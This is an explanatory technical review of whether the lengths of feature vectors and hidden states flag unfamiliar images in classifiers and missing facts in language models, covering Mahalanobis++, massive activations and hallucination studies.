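Every vector that reaches the final layer therefore has length 10, and the classifier must separate the classes by direction alone. The network also uses this rescaled vector to choose a label for a new image. To decide whether the image is OOD, it skips the division by ‖φ‖ and computes its output probabilities from φ/τ, so the original length affects them. If the highest probability is too low, the detector rejects the image.

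In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average norm before rescaling was between 0.9 and 1 for ID images and about 0.15 for OOD images. Dividing the vectors by τ increases their lengths to about 10 and 1.5 before they reach the final layer. Shorter vectors produce logits that are closer together, which lowers the highest probability. Used as a detection score, this probability had an average FPR95 of 19.7%, compared with 53.4% on a network with ordinary training.

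The gap in length is surprising because the training loss doesn't reward long vectors. Doubling φ leaves h unchanged, so it can't improve the classification of a training image. Regmi and colleagues attribute the gap to missing features, much as Dietterich and Guyer do.

The detector in *T2FNorm* uses the norm only through its effect on the output probabilities. According to Müller and Hein, Haas and colleagues independently proposed the same kind of training in 2024 but used the norm of the unnormalised vector as the score. Both methods require a developer to train the network with detection in mind, which is a serious limitation for large pretrained models because few developers can retrain them.

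### When unfamiliar images have longer vectors

In 2025, Müller and Hein found that the usual difference in norms was often reversed in pretrained ImageNet classifiers. Their OOD photographs came from NINCO, whose creators had checked the images to exclude ImageNet objects. These photographs tended to have larger feature norms than the ImageNet images, while synthetic noise images tended to have smaller ones.

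On such a model, a detector that rejects short vectors could catch the noise but do worse than guessing on natural photographs. Müller and Hein conclude that norm-based detectors, including the negative-aware norm, may need special training schemes. They also note that the earlier evidence came mostly from simple networks trained for a long time.

That criticism explains only part of the disagreement. Yu et al. and Park et al. both obtained useful results from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but they tested it on different OOD images. Müller and Hein compare the distributions of norms for NINCO and ImageNet, but their main comparison of detectors doesn't include a threshold on the norm alone. Park et al.'s results also vary with the test set. On ImageNet-O, a collection of natural images, the negative-aware norm accepted 88% of the OOD images as in-distribution at the usual threshold.

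Kang and colleagues' explanation predicts smaller norms, but they report two clear exceptions. In the first, they tested a digit classifier on images deliberately altered to cause errors. The altered digits had larger norms than the originals throughout the network, so a detector based on the norm would give them a better score than the genuine images. Kang and colleagues suggest that the alterations make an image's vectors line up better with the network's weights, the reverse of what they observed for rotated digits.

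The second exception involves ordinary damage to an image. Kang and colleagues trained a model to estimate age from photographs of faces, then degraded the test photographs. Blurring lowered the norm in an inner layer, while impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, raised it. The model also predicted higher ages for the noisy faces. Kang and colleagues suspect it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, so the noise activated a feature it already had.

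This case shows why strange inputs can still activate features the model has learned. The noise is new to the model, but it may activate the wrinkle feature just as much as a familiar face with many wrinkles does.

### Why short vectors can also look familiar

The Mahalanobis distance, mentioned in the previous section, offers an alternative to a norm threshold, but it can fail on short vectors. It summarises the training data with an average vector μ_c for each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary around their class averages. The squared distance from a new feature vector φ to class c is

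d_c = (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

If the coordinates vary independently, the formula squares each coordinate's deviation, divides it by that coordinate's variance, and adds up the results. The detector rejects the input if its distance to the nearest class is too large.

When feature vectors have many coordinates, a vector near zero can be closer to a class average than a typical training image of that class is. Suppose feature vectors have 100 coordinates, each with a variance of 4, and one class has the average (10, 0, …, 0). For images of this class, each coordinate contributes 1 to the squared distance on average, for a total of 100. The zero vector differs from the class average only in the first coordinate, so its squared distance is 10²/4 = 25.

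Now take an OOD image whose vector points in an unrelated direction:

| OOD vector | Squared distance to the class | Compared with the training average of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 30, 0, …, 0) | (10² + 30²)/4 = 250 | Much farther |
| (0, 15, 0, …, 0) | (10² + 15²)/4 ≈ 81 | Closer |
| (0, 0, 0, …, 0) | 10²/4 = 25 | Much closer |

The direction is wrong in the first two rows, but the detector rejects the image only if its vector is long enough.

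Müller and Hein found the same pattern in SwinV2-B, a transformer for images. They scaled the vectors of out-of-distribution images from NINCO by various factors and left those of the ImageNet images unchanged. The Mahalanobis detector rejected every NINCO image when they doubled the vectors, and accepted every one when they halved the vectors or shrank them further, down to zero.

The Mahalanobis detector accepts many NINCO images as in-distribution even without artificial shrinking of their feature vectors. Their norms tend to be larger than those of ImageNet images but vary widely, and a large fraction are small enough to produce a low distance. The detector had an FPR95 of 58.2% on this model, and it tends to miss OOD images with short vectors. A norm threshold misses OOD images whose vectors are long.

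The same weakness explains some errors on very simple images. A plain black or single-colour picture produces little activity in the network, so its vector tends to be short. Müller and Hein tested detectors on 17 sets of such synthetic images and counted a detector as failing on a set if it accepted at least 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis detector failed on 10 of the 17 sets with SwinV2 and on 14 with a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images with text.

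They trace the problem to the assumptions behind the distance. It treats each class as a Gaussian cloud around its average, with the same spread for all classes. In a high-dimensional cloud of this kind, nearly all vectors have a length close to

√(‖μ_c‖² + tr Σ)

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. In the example, that is √(100 + 400), or about 22. The norms in SwinV2-B varied far more than this, both within classes and between them. Müller and Hein attribute the strong link between norm and distance to the differences between classes.

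### What happens when the detector ignores length

As a remedy, Müller and Hein propose Mahalanobis++, which divides every feature vector by its L2 norm. It normalizes the training images' vectors before computing the class averages and covariance matrix, and each new image's vector before computing its distance. All vectors then have length 1, so an OOD image can't pass as in-distribution just because its vector is short.

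They tested the change on 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets. It lowered the average FPR95 in 41 of the models, and the mean over all 44 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. It also eliminated every failure on the synthetic images for SwinV2 and the CLIP model. The gains on NINCO were larger:

| Model | FPR95 on NINCO with length | FPR95 on NINCO without length |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 58.2% | 31.3% |
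| ViT-B/16, augreg | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| Average of 44 models | 53.8% | 42.9% |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and "augreg" is a training recipe that combines image augmentation with regularisation, which discourages overfitting. The augreg model was one of the three that did not benefit from removing the length on the five datasets, and it lost a few points. Its norms varied little and had no visible correlation with the Mahalanobis distance, so there was almost nothing to correct.

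Discarding the vectors' length isn't enough to make a good detector. Two methods that compare an image with its nearest neighbours among the training images also use normalised vectors, but their average FPR95 over the 44 models was 48.9% and 44.8%, worse than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The gain from Mahalanobis++ therefore depends on how well the distance captures the remaining differences in direction.

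The norm also affects detectors that use the highest logit. If the final layer has no biases, the logit for class k is

logit_k = ‖φ‖ · ‖w_k‖ · cos θ_k

where w_k is the weight vector for the class and θ_k is the angle between it and φ. Suppose the weight vectors have length 1. An ID image with norm 10 and a cosine of 0.8 gets a logit of 8. An OOD image with norm 20 and a cosine of only 0.4 also gets 8, although it is a much poorer match for the class.

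*Decoupling MaxLogit* (2023) separated the cosine's contribution from the norm's and found that the norm hurt detection. Yu and colleagues partly solved this by replacing the last block's norm with the norm from the block that NormRatio had chosen. For a detector that combines all the logits into one score, this lowered the average FPR95 from 29.7% to 17.6% on ResNet18 and from 46.5% to 35.4% on VGG11. So a norm can improve a logit-based score, but the norm of the vector that produces the logits may be the wrong one to use.

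### What determines the sign and strength of the effect

Architecture affects detection even when two networks contain the same kinds of layers. Yu and colleagues trained a standard ResNet18, whose blocks apply a convolution, then batch normalisation, then ReLU, and a version that applies batch normalisation and ReLU before the convolution. FeatureNorm's average FPR95 was 25.7% with the standard order and 21.0% with the other.

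Their explanation involves the block's last step, which adds the block's output to its input. Batch normalisation relies on statistics from the training images, so an unusual image can produce large values, and adding them to the input makes the norm larger still. If a convolution comes last, its filters respond only weakly to an unfamiliar image, so the addition has less effect. The change improved detection on Places365, where FPR95 fell from 62.5% to 49.3%, but worsened it on textures, where FPR95 rose from 31.2% to 36.9%.

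Some architectures remove much of the signal before it can be measured. Park and colleagues point out that a vision transformer ends with layer normalisation, which can cancel differences in length. They therefore froze a transformer trained on ImageNet, trained a small projection head on top of it, and measured the head's hidden layer. The negative-aware norm of this new layer gave a usable average AUROC of 0.856, but the plain L1 norm was again weak, at 0.638.

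The two ViT-B/16 models in the table above provide the best evidence for the effect of the **training recipe**. They have the same architecture and started from the same pretrained checkpoint, differing only in the learning rate and image augmentation used in the final stage of training. The augreg2 model was slightly more accurate on ImageNet (85.1% against 84.5%), but its norms varied much more and its unnormalised Mahalanobis detector was far worse. Classification accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's norms vary or how well this detector works.

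The training objective can matter as much. Park and colleagues applied the negative-aware norm to several models trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD images. FPR95 was 1.3% for a network trained with class labels in the usual way, 22.0% for one trained without labels, and 73.8% for one trained with CIDER, a method that arranges normalised vectors into well-separated groups. A nearest-neighbour detector on the CIDER model accepted only 4.4% of the same images, so the model did separate them from its training data, but the norm didn't reflect that separation. These comparisons are less controlled than the one between the two transformers. For example, Park and colleagues averaged the score over shifted copies of each image for the network trained without labels.

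The CIDER result also limits what one can conclude from *T2FNorm*. Both methods normalise vectors during training, but the norm before normalisation was a strong signal with T2FNorm, while the negative-aware norm was a poor one with CIDER. Removing length from the training objective therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that unfamiliar images will have shorter vectors.

How well a layer's norms detect unfamiliar images depends on how those images differ from the training data. Yu and colleagues tracked the norms of several image sets across the network's blocks. House numbers are visually simple, and their norms stayed below those of the CIFAR-10 images until the last block, where the difference disappeared. Resized photographs of scenes contain much more detail. Their norms were higher than those of the CIFAR-10 images in the early blocks, which respond to edges, but fell in deeper blocks,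 which respond to more abstract patterns.

A threshold in an early block would therefore reject house numbers and accept detailed scenes, and it would partly measure visual complexity rather than familiarity. This may also explain why FeatureNorm did well on resized, detailed scenes in WRN28, which has many deep blocks (8.1% FPR95), and badly in the shallower VGG11 (71.2%).

Places365 was difficult for a different reason. According to Yu and colleagues, its images are about as complex as those in CIFAR-10 and differ mainly in what they show. Detecting them is therefore more like detecting an unfamiliar subject than an odd-looking input. FeatureNorm's FPR95 on these images was at least 48% in all three CIFAR-10 networks with the standard block designs.

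NormRatio can guide the choice of layer, but its shuffled images represent only one kind of unfamiliar input, with plenty of detail but no intact object. A developer who expects blank images, noise or intact objects from new classes would need to test those separately, because a layer that separates shuffled images from the originals may not separate these other inputs from familiar ones.

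## What sets the size of a hidden state in a language model?

In a plain image classifier, a longer feature vector produces larger logits, so its length affects how confident the classifier is. Most current language models remove this effect by rescaling each hidden state to a standard length before using it. Vectors in the residual stream still vary widely in length, mostly because of the layer, the token's position and a few coordinates with extremely large values. Any effect of missing knowledge on length has to be distinguished from the effects of these factors.

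### Normalisation discards the length

Llama and many other models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. For a vector h with d coordinates,

RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · hᵢ / RMS(h)

The model learns a gain gᵢ for each coordinate and applies the same gains to every input. If all gains are 1, the normalised vector always has length √d, which is 64 for a model with 4,096 coordinates.

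Each block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original:

h_new = h + F(RMSNorm(h))

Here F is the attention or feed-forward block. This arrangement, called pre-norm, leaves the running sum itself unnormalised. After the last block, the model normalises once more and multiplies by a weight matrix W to get a logit for each token:

logits = W · RMSNorm(h)

Multiplying the final h by ten also multiplies RMS(h) by ten, and the two factors cancel. For example, (3, 4) has an RMS of 3.54 and (30, 40) has an RMS of 35.4, so with gains of 1 both become (0.85, 1.13). The logits and probabilities are therefore the same. In practice the cancellation is very slightly inexact because the code adds a small constant under the square root, as *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) shows.

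A linear classifier without normalisation or biases computes its logits as Wh, where W is its weight matrix and h is the hidden state, so making h ten times larger makes the logits ten times larger. If there are two classes with logits of 2 and 1, the classifier gives the first class a probability of 73%. Making h ten times larger raises the logits to 20 and 10, and that probability to above 99.99%.

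### There is no unknown class

The hidden-classifier account from Park and colleagues explains a small norm as low confidence, so it depends on the link that normalisation removes. The hidden classifier keeps only the signs of the matrix that maps a layer's vector to the logits. For the final hidden state of a language model, that matrix is

C = W · diag(g) / RMS(h)

where diag(g) multiplies each coordinate by its gain. RMS(h) is positive, so it changes no signs, and the hidden classifier ignores it. Multiplying h by ten therefore makes both the L1 norm and the hidden logits ten times larger while the model's real logits stay the same. The inequality that Park and colleagues proved still holds, but a large hidden logit no longer has to mean a confident model.

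The theorem also assumes a simple stack of layers in which a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately. A language model's residual stream is instead a sum of many blocks' outputs, its entries can be positive or negative, and attention mixes in information from other tokens.

The task is also different. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes next-token prediction as a series of classification problems over the vocabulary. The vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens (128,256 in Llama 3 8B), not a list of the subjects or facts the model knows. A photo of an airplane has no correct label in a classifier of cats and dogs, but a prompt about Brenda Johnston's birthplace has a correct continuation, which the model can spell with tokens it has seen many times.

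A model's confidence in the next token is therefore a poor measure of its knowledge of the subject. After "was born in the city of", a model can give place names a high total probability without singling out the right one. After "The weather today is", it may spread its probability over many words because many would fit. Even if the hidden-classifier account applied to language models, a small norm would only indicate an uncertain next token, and that could result from either missing knowledge or many acceptable continuations.

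### What length does inside the model

Length matters more in the middle of the network because later blocks still add updates to the vector, and a given update turns a longer vector less. Adding (0, 2) to (10, 0) turns it by about 11 degrees, while adding the same update to (100, 0) turns it by about 1 degree. The block receives the same normalised vector in both cases, so it can't scale its update to the original length.

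In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems and divided the length of each layer's contribution by the length of the residual stream it was added to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Later layers could learn larger weights to keep up with the growing residual stream, but weight decay discourages that. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes the same argument and attributes the weak use of deep layers to norm growth.

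If an unfamiliar name did produce a shorter vector in a middle layer, later layers could change the vector's direction more easily. The model might then give an uncertain answer or a confident wrong one.

A vector's length also affects training. If a vector is ten times as long, the same small change to it alters its normalised copy by only a tenth as much, so the gradient passing back through the normalisation is a tenth of the size. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) therefore describes size as having little effect on the forward pass but mattering for the gradients in the backward pass. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that models learn some of their largest activations because these dampen strong gradients at particular tokens. A vector may therefore be long because that helped stabilise training, regardless of what the current question is about.

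### Growth over depth

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer, or almost fivefold in total. A 10% difference in norm is therefore about as large as the normal growth over two layers.

Their preferred explanation is that a model can't easily erase old information from the running sum. Cancelling a vector exactly requires its original size, which normalisation removes from a block's input. It is easier to write new information at a slightly larger size than the old. The pattern isn't universal, since the norm grew faster than exponentially in two small models and fell in some layers of several models from the research group EleutherAI.

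Most of the growth seems to come from the weights. When Heimersheim and Turner fed random vectors of a fixed size to the feed-forward blocks, the outputs still grew between layers 30 and 43, at the same rate as the real outputs. They also found that the attention weights grew at about the same rate as the attention outputs.

The input can affect the size of a hidden state because two normalised vectors of equal length can produce outputs of different lengths if one contains more of the features that a block responds to. This resembles the missing-features explanation for image classifiers, and it is probably the best reason to expect some effect in language models. An unfamiliar name might activate fewer features, so each block would add a smaller update and the resulting hidden state would have a smaller norm. Only experiments can show whether this difference is large enough to detect, and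 in many hidden states a few very large coordinates would hide it.

### A few enormous numbers

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found single coordinates thousands of times larger than the rest. They call a value a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In one middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. By comparison, a vector of 4,096 numbers of median size would have a length of about 13.

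These values appear in fixed places. In LLaMA2-7B they are in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. They first appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them at words such as "and" and "of".

Massive activations depend very little on what the text is about. Across 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive activations to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead didn't change accuracy, so the model uses them as constants.

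One use of these constants is to create attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The attention weights of each token have to add up to 1, so an attention head with nothing useful to retrieve must still put the weight somewhere, and a sink is a harmless place for it. After normalisation, tokens with massive activations all become nearly the same vector, which makes them easy for a head to distinguish from other tokens.

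Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the values to one or two early layers, where a feed-forward block strongly amplifies any vector that points in a particular direction. A late block cancels the result by adding values of the opposite sign. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input controls whether the amplification happens. The first token's vector ends up pointing in the amplified direction almost regardless of what the token is, because the token can attend only to itself and the attention blocks therefore apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text.

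Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every vocabulary item in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and at least 98% of the items produced massive activations. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose vectors had apparently moved little from their random starting values. Little training on a single character does go with a smaller norm here, but only at the first position, so this effect wouldn't help detect that a model knows little about an obscure person whose name consists of common tokens.

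The same paper shows that the size of these values has little to do with what a model has learned. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models and recorded each model's largest activation and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Model | Largest activation | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard design, 100 billion training tokens | 3,818 | 10.1 |
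| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 520 | 9.8 |
| Extra output normalisation, with input normalisation only for attention's queries and keys | 92 | 10.0 |
| Standard design, 200 billion training tokens | 1,848 | 9.5 |

The largest activation varied by a factor of more than 100 among models that predicted text about equally well. The model trained on twice as much data predicted text best, and its largest activation was half that of the standard model. But massive activations can persist through a design change, as they did when *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) split the residual stream into two channels.

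### How one coordinate can hide a change in all the others

Suppose a hidden state has 4,095 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 1,000. Its L2 norm is

√(4,095 × 1² + 1,000²) ≈ 1,002.05

If missing knowledge shrinks all the small coordinates by 10%, the norm becomes

√(4,095 × 0.9² + 1,000²) ≈ 1,001.66

With the large coordinate included, the L2 norm falls by about 0.04%. Without it, the norm falls by the full 10%, from 64.0 to 57.6. The large coordinate affects the L1 norm less because the L1 norm doesn't square the values. Even with that coordinate included, the L1 norm falls by 8%, from 5,095 to 4,685.5.

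The large coordinate also adds noise to the norm. In LLaMA2-7B, the standard deviation of the largest activation was more than 5% of its average. In the example, a 5% rise in the large coordinate would change the norm more than a hundred times as much as the 10% fall in all the other coordinates.

Massive activations affect only a few tokens, but some coordinates are large at nearly every token. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to five "rogue dimensions" dominated measures of similarity between hidden states in four earlier models. In the last layer of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates averaged 180 while the others averaged close to zero, so that coordinate accounts for nearly all of the vector's length.

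Large coordinates aren't necessarily important to a model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the predictions changed. The coordinates that contributed most to the similarity between hidden states did not have a correspondingly large effect on the predictions. They were strongly correlated with a token's position and with punctuation.

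To remedy this, they standardise each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This puts all coordinates on the same scale but changes what the norm measures. The norm of the standardised vector is a simple version of the Mahalanobis distance between the hidden state and the average hidden state. Unusual inputs should increase this distance, whereas in image classifiers they reduce the raw norm. A researcher who switches from the raw norm to the standardised one therefore has to reverse the prediction.

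### Words, positions and templates

The vector that a model looks up for a token, before any layer processes it, already varies in length with the token's frequency. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reviews evidence that frequent tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones. A detector that treats greater length as a sign of familiarity would need the opposite pattern. But *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found a less simple relationship in OLMo-1B early in training. When the model used the same vectors for input and output, their length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell. In a version with separate input vectors, those vectors had barely changed from their starting lengths.

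*Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) reports that a word tends to have a longer vector if it strongly changes which other words are likely nearby. The paper found a similar, approximate relationship for hidden states in Llama 2, where the squared distance from a reference vector rose as the model's prediction moved further from a neutral one. This fits the idea that an ill-informed model falls back on a generic prediction. However, the paper's distance is measured from the reference vector rather than from zero, as the raw norm is.

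Frequency seems to matter less in deeper layers. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) scored tokens by how unusual their hidden states were. The scores tracked word frequency closely in the lower layers and much less in the upper ones. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the norm in a middle layer of eight models accounted for at most 1.3% of the variation in the current token's log frequency, but 17% to 26% of the variation in its log position.

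They also tried to predict the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The norm accounted for 2% to 5.5% of the variation, and the full hidden state for 62% to 76%. Hidden states thus contain a lot of information about the model's uncertainty, but a linear fit recovers very little of it from the norm alone. Because the fit included the first token of each text, a few huge norms may have masked a relationship among ordinary tokens.

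Leaving out the first token fixes the problem in some models. Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variation between hidden states lies along a single direction. In Pythia-1.4B, a hidden state's position along this direction was almost perfectly correlated with its norm, so a large share of variation along it suggests that a few very long vectors dominate.

| Model | Share along one direction, all tokens | Share without the first token |
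|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with start marker | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The start marker is a special token normally placed at the beginning of a text for many models. The two Llama rows differ only in whether it was included, so whether dropping one token is enough depends on a small formatting detail. *House of Cards* (2024) shows how this can happen in Mistral-7B, where the massive activation is normally on the first full stop. Adding a start marker moves the massive activation to the marker, and the full stop becomes an ordinary token.

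For Qwen models, removing very long vectors wherever they occur works better. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, excluding tokens with norms more than five times the median removed only 0.8% of all tokens and lowered the share from 99.7% to 2.9%.

A prompt's length affects the score if the score is an average over its tokens. Suppose the first token has a norm of 1,000 and every other token has a norm of 50. The average is 97.5 for a prompt of 20 tokens and 59.5 for one of 100. A detector that flags prompts with low averages could flag the longer one even if the model can answer both correctly.

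### What to fix before measuring

Before comparing activation norms between two groups of questions, an experimenter has to make several choices, each of which guards against a different error.

| Choice | Reasonable rule | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Pick one layer on separate data | Mistaking growth over depth, or a lucky layer, for an effect of knowledge |
| Token | Use the same token of the same template, and never the first | Comparing a massive activation with an ordinary token |
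| Before or after normalisation | Measure the residual stream before it | Measuring a length that the model has just made nearly constant |
| Excluded dimensions | Choose them on separate data, and report results with and without them | Letting one coordinate create or hide a difference |
| Length | Match the groups on prompt length and token position | Treating long questions as unfamiliar ones |

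The rule about tokens is easy to break by accident. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or newline carries massive activations. If a prompt's only full stop is its last character, the massive activations fall on the prompt's last token, while a similar prompt with an earlier full stop has ordinary activations there.

Norms measured after normalisation can still differ, because the gains stretch some coordinates more than others. These differences depend only on the vector's direction, so they don't measure its original length.

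When the prompt template is fixed, the remaining differences in norm can be small. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a model on facts about one set of invented names, then on facts about another, and asked about both sets with the same prompt. In one layer, the average norm was 24.09 at one token of the prompt and 10.75 at the next. At any one token, the averages for the two sets of names differed by at most 4.5%.

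The largest difference was at the last token, where the average norm was 16.14 for names learned later and 15.43 for names learned earlier. If the norms in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, this gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67. At another token, the average norms were identical, but a probe could still distinguish the two groups about 70% of the time.

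## Are hidden states smaller when a language model lacks the fact?

Hidden states are slightly smaller on average, but only for some kinds of error. In the most direct test, by Cheang and colleagues, the norms of LLaMA-3-8B's hidden states for a person's name were up to about 5% smaller when it guessed wrong about a fact than when it answered correctly. When a strong but misleading association caused the error, the norms were about the same as for correct answers. Whether a 5% difference could serve as a warning depends on how much norms vary from question to question. The difference may also reflect how famous the person is more than whether the model knows the fact.

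### Guesses and false associations

Cheang and colleagues took facts about people from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. They used only four relations (father, mother, spouse and date of birth), whose answers are unambiguous and easy to check. They turned each fact into an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". Two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, completed 12,293 of these sentences, always choosing the most probable next token. If the name in a completion didn't match Wikidata's answer, another language model judged whether the completion was correct.

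Cheang and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject's name. They blocked attention to the name, which keeps information about the person from reaching the end of the prompt, and compared the model's output probabilities with and without the block. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. A wrong answer counts as an associated hallucination if the change is larger than the average change for correct answers, and as an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

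In the earlier examples, if a model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston, "Portland" is a guess that would suit almost any name. Hiding her name should change the probabilities very little, so the answer is an unassociated hallucination. "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace is an associated hallucination because it depends on his link to the city. The dataset has no questions about cities, but a comparable error in it would be to name a person's famous uncle as the father.

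LLaMA completed 29% of the sentences correctly, 11% with associated hallucinations and 60% with unassociated ones. Mistral's results were similar, with 27% correct, 10% associated and 62% unassociated.

The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. It is the average for correct answers, and some of those must fall below it, so a wrong answer can depend on the name as much as many correct ones do and still count as unassociated.

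### A 5% difference

For each prompt, Cheang and colleagues averaged the L2 norm over the tokens of the subject's name. They then averaged these values across each category of prompts and divided by the average for correct answers. In LLaMA-3-8B, the ratio for unassociated hallucinations was below 1 in nearly every layer and fell to about 0.95 in layers 10 to 15. The ratio for associated hallucinations stayed close to 1 throughout. Mistral's early layers also had clearly smaller norms for unassociated hallucinations than for associated ones.

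A 5% difference is about as large as the normal growth over one layer in GPT2-XL, so other influences on the norm could easily produce it. Obscure names may have more tokens, or rarer ones. The name also comes later in a question about a father than in "The birth date of [subject] is", so if the model gets one relation right more often than the other, the groups will differ in the position of the name as well as in knowledge. Massive activations at the first token are a less likely cause, because every prompt starts with "The".

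Cheang and colleagues found some support for the mechanism that Kang and colleagues had proposed for image classifiers, in which unfamiliar inputs align poorly with the directions that the weights respond to. For the last weight matrix in a feed-forward block, they measured how much of the input's squared length lies along the matrix's strongest directions. When this share is lower, the output tends to be shorter, so the block adds less to the residual stream. In both models, at the layer where the norm for unassociated hallucinations differed most, the share was significantly lower for them than for associated hallucinations.

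The difference carries over to the information that the name sends to the end of the prompt. At each layer, attention adds the following vector to the last token:

a = Σ (attention weight on name token k in head h) × (what head h reads from token k)

The sum runs over all name tokens and all attention heads. In LLaMA's middle layers, the vector a was long for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but shorter for unassociated ones. This result is partly circular, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge, because they had used the same attention flow to label the errors. Their better evidence comes from directly corrupting the hidden states of the name or of the last token, which changed the model's predictions a lot for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but much less for unassociated ones.

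Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) found a similar pattern earlier, in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, but interpreted it more optimistically. They gave LLaMA-2 models questions followed by either a correct or a false answer, then stopped the last token from attending to the question in layer 20 and above. This moved the final hidden state farther, in L2 distance, when the answer was correct. They took results like this as evidence that models have some awareness of hallucination, but they didn't separate false answers by how strongly the model associated them with the subject. Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that the difference could largely disappear for strongly associated false answers like "Chicago".

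### From a gap to a detector

A ratio of two averages can't show how well a threshold would work, because it leaves out how much the norms vary within each group. Suppose the norms for known and unknown facts both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, sd. If someone picks one question at random from each group, the difference between the two norms is also normally distributed. Its mean is the gap between the groups and its standard deviation is √2 · sd. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

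AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 · sd))

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table applies the formula to a gap equal to 5% of the mean norm. The last column gives the share of unknown facts that would pass a threshold set to accept 95% of known facts.

| Standard deviation, as a share of the mean | AUROC | Unknown facts let through |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.92 | 36% |
| 5% | 0.76 | 74% |
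| 10% | 0.64 | 87% |

A detector with the same 5% gap could therefore be good or nearly useless. Cheang and colleagues report only the ratio, so we can't tell which from their result.

Assuming normal distributions is reasonable for at least one score computed from hidden states. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) measured how far the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-1.5B's answers lay along a direction linked to correctness. Normal curves fitted to the scores for right and wrong answers predicted an AUROC of 0.691, close to the measured 0.693.

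There appears to be no published AUROC for a plain activation norm on factual questions. The closest substitute is a test of GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026) compared three sets of 15 prompts. The first set combined technical terms that the model had almost certainly never seen together, such as "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene". The second contained vague openings such as "It is", and the third contained ambiguous ones such as "The bank announced record levels of". The model continued each prompt for 60 tokens, and Korun measured the last layer's hidden state at every step.

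The average norm was 237.3 for the technical prompts, 245.8 for the vague ones and 243.6 for the ambiguous ones. The technical prompts had the lowest average in 19 of 20 runs with different random seeds, but the groups overlapped heavily. The typical rank-biserial correlation was −0.28, which corresponds to an AUROC of (1 + 0.28)/2, or 0.64. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (Korun, 2026) used 30 prompts in each set and found weaker correlations of −0.21 and −0.16, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.605 and 0.58.

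Even these figures don't measure missing facts. The prompts are not questions, and Korun did not check whether the continuations were false. The technical prompts also contain rare tokens, which could lower the norm for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Token frequency clearly affected another measurement in the first study. GPT-2's hidden states were smaller after technical prompts, but the input vectors of the words it generated were longer (3.22 against 3.11 after the other prompts), apparently because those words were rarer.

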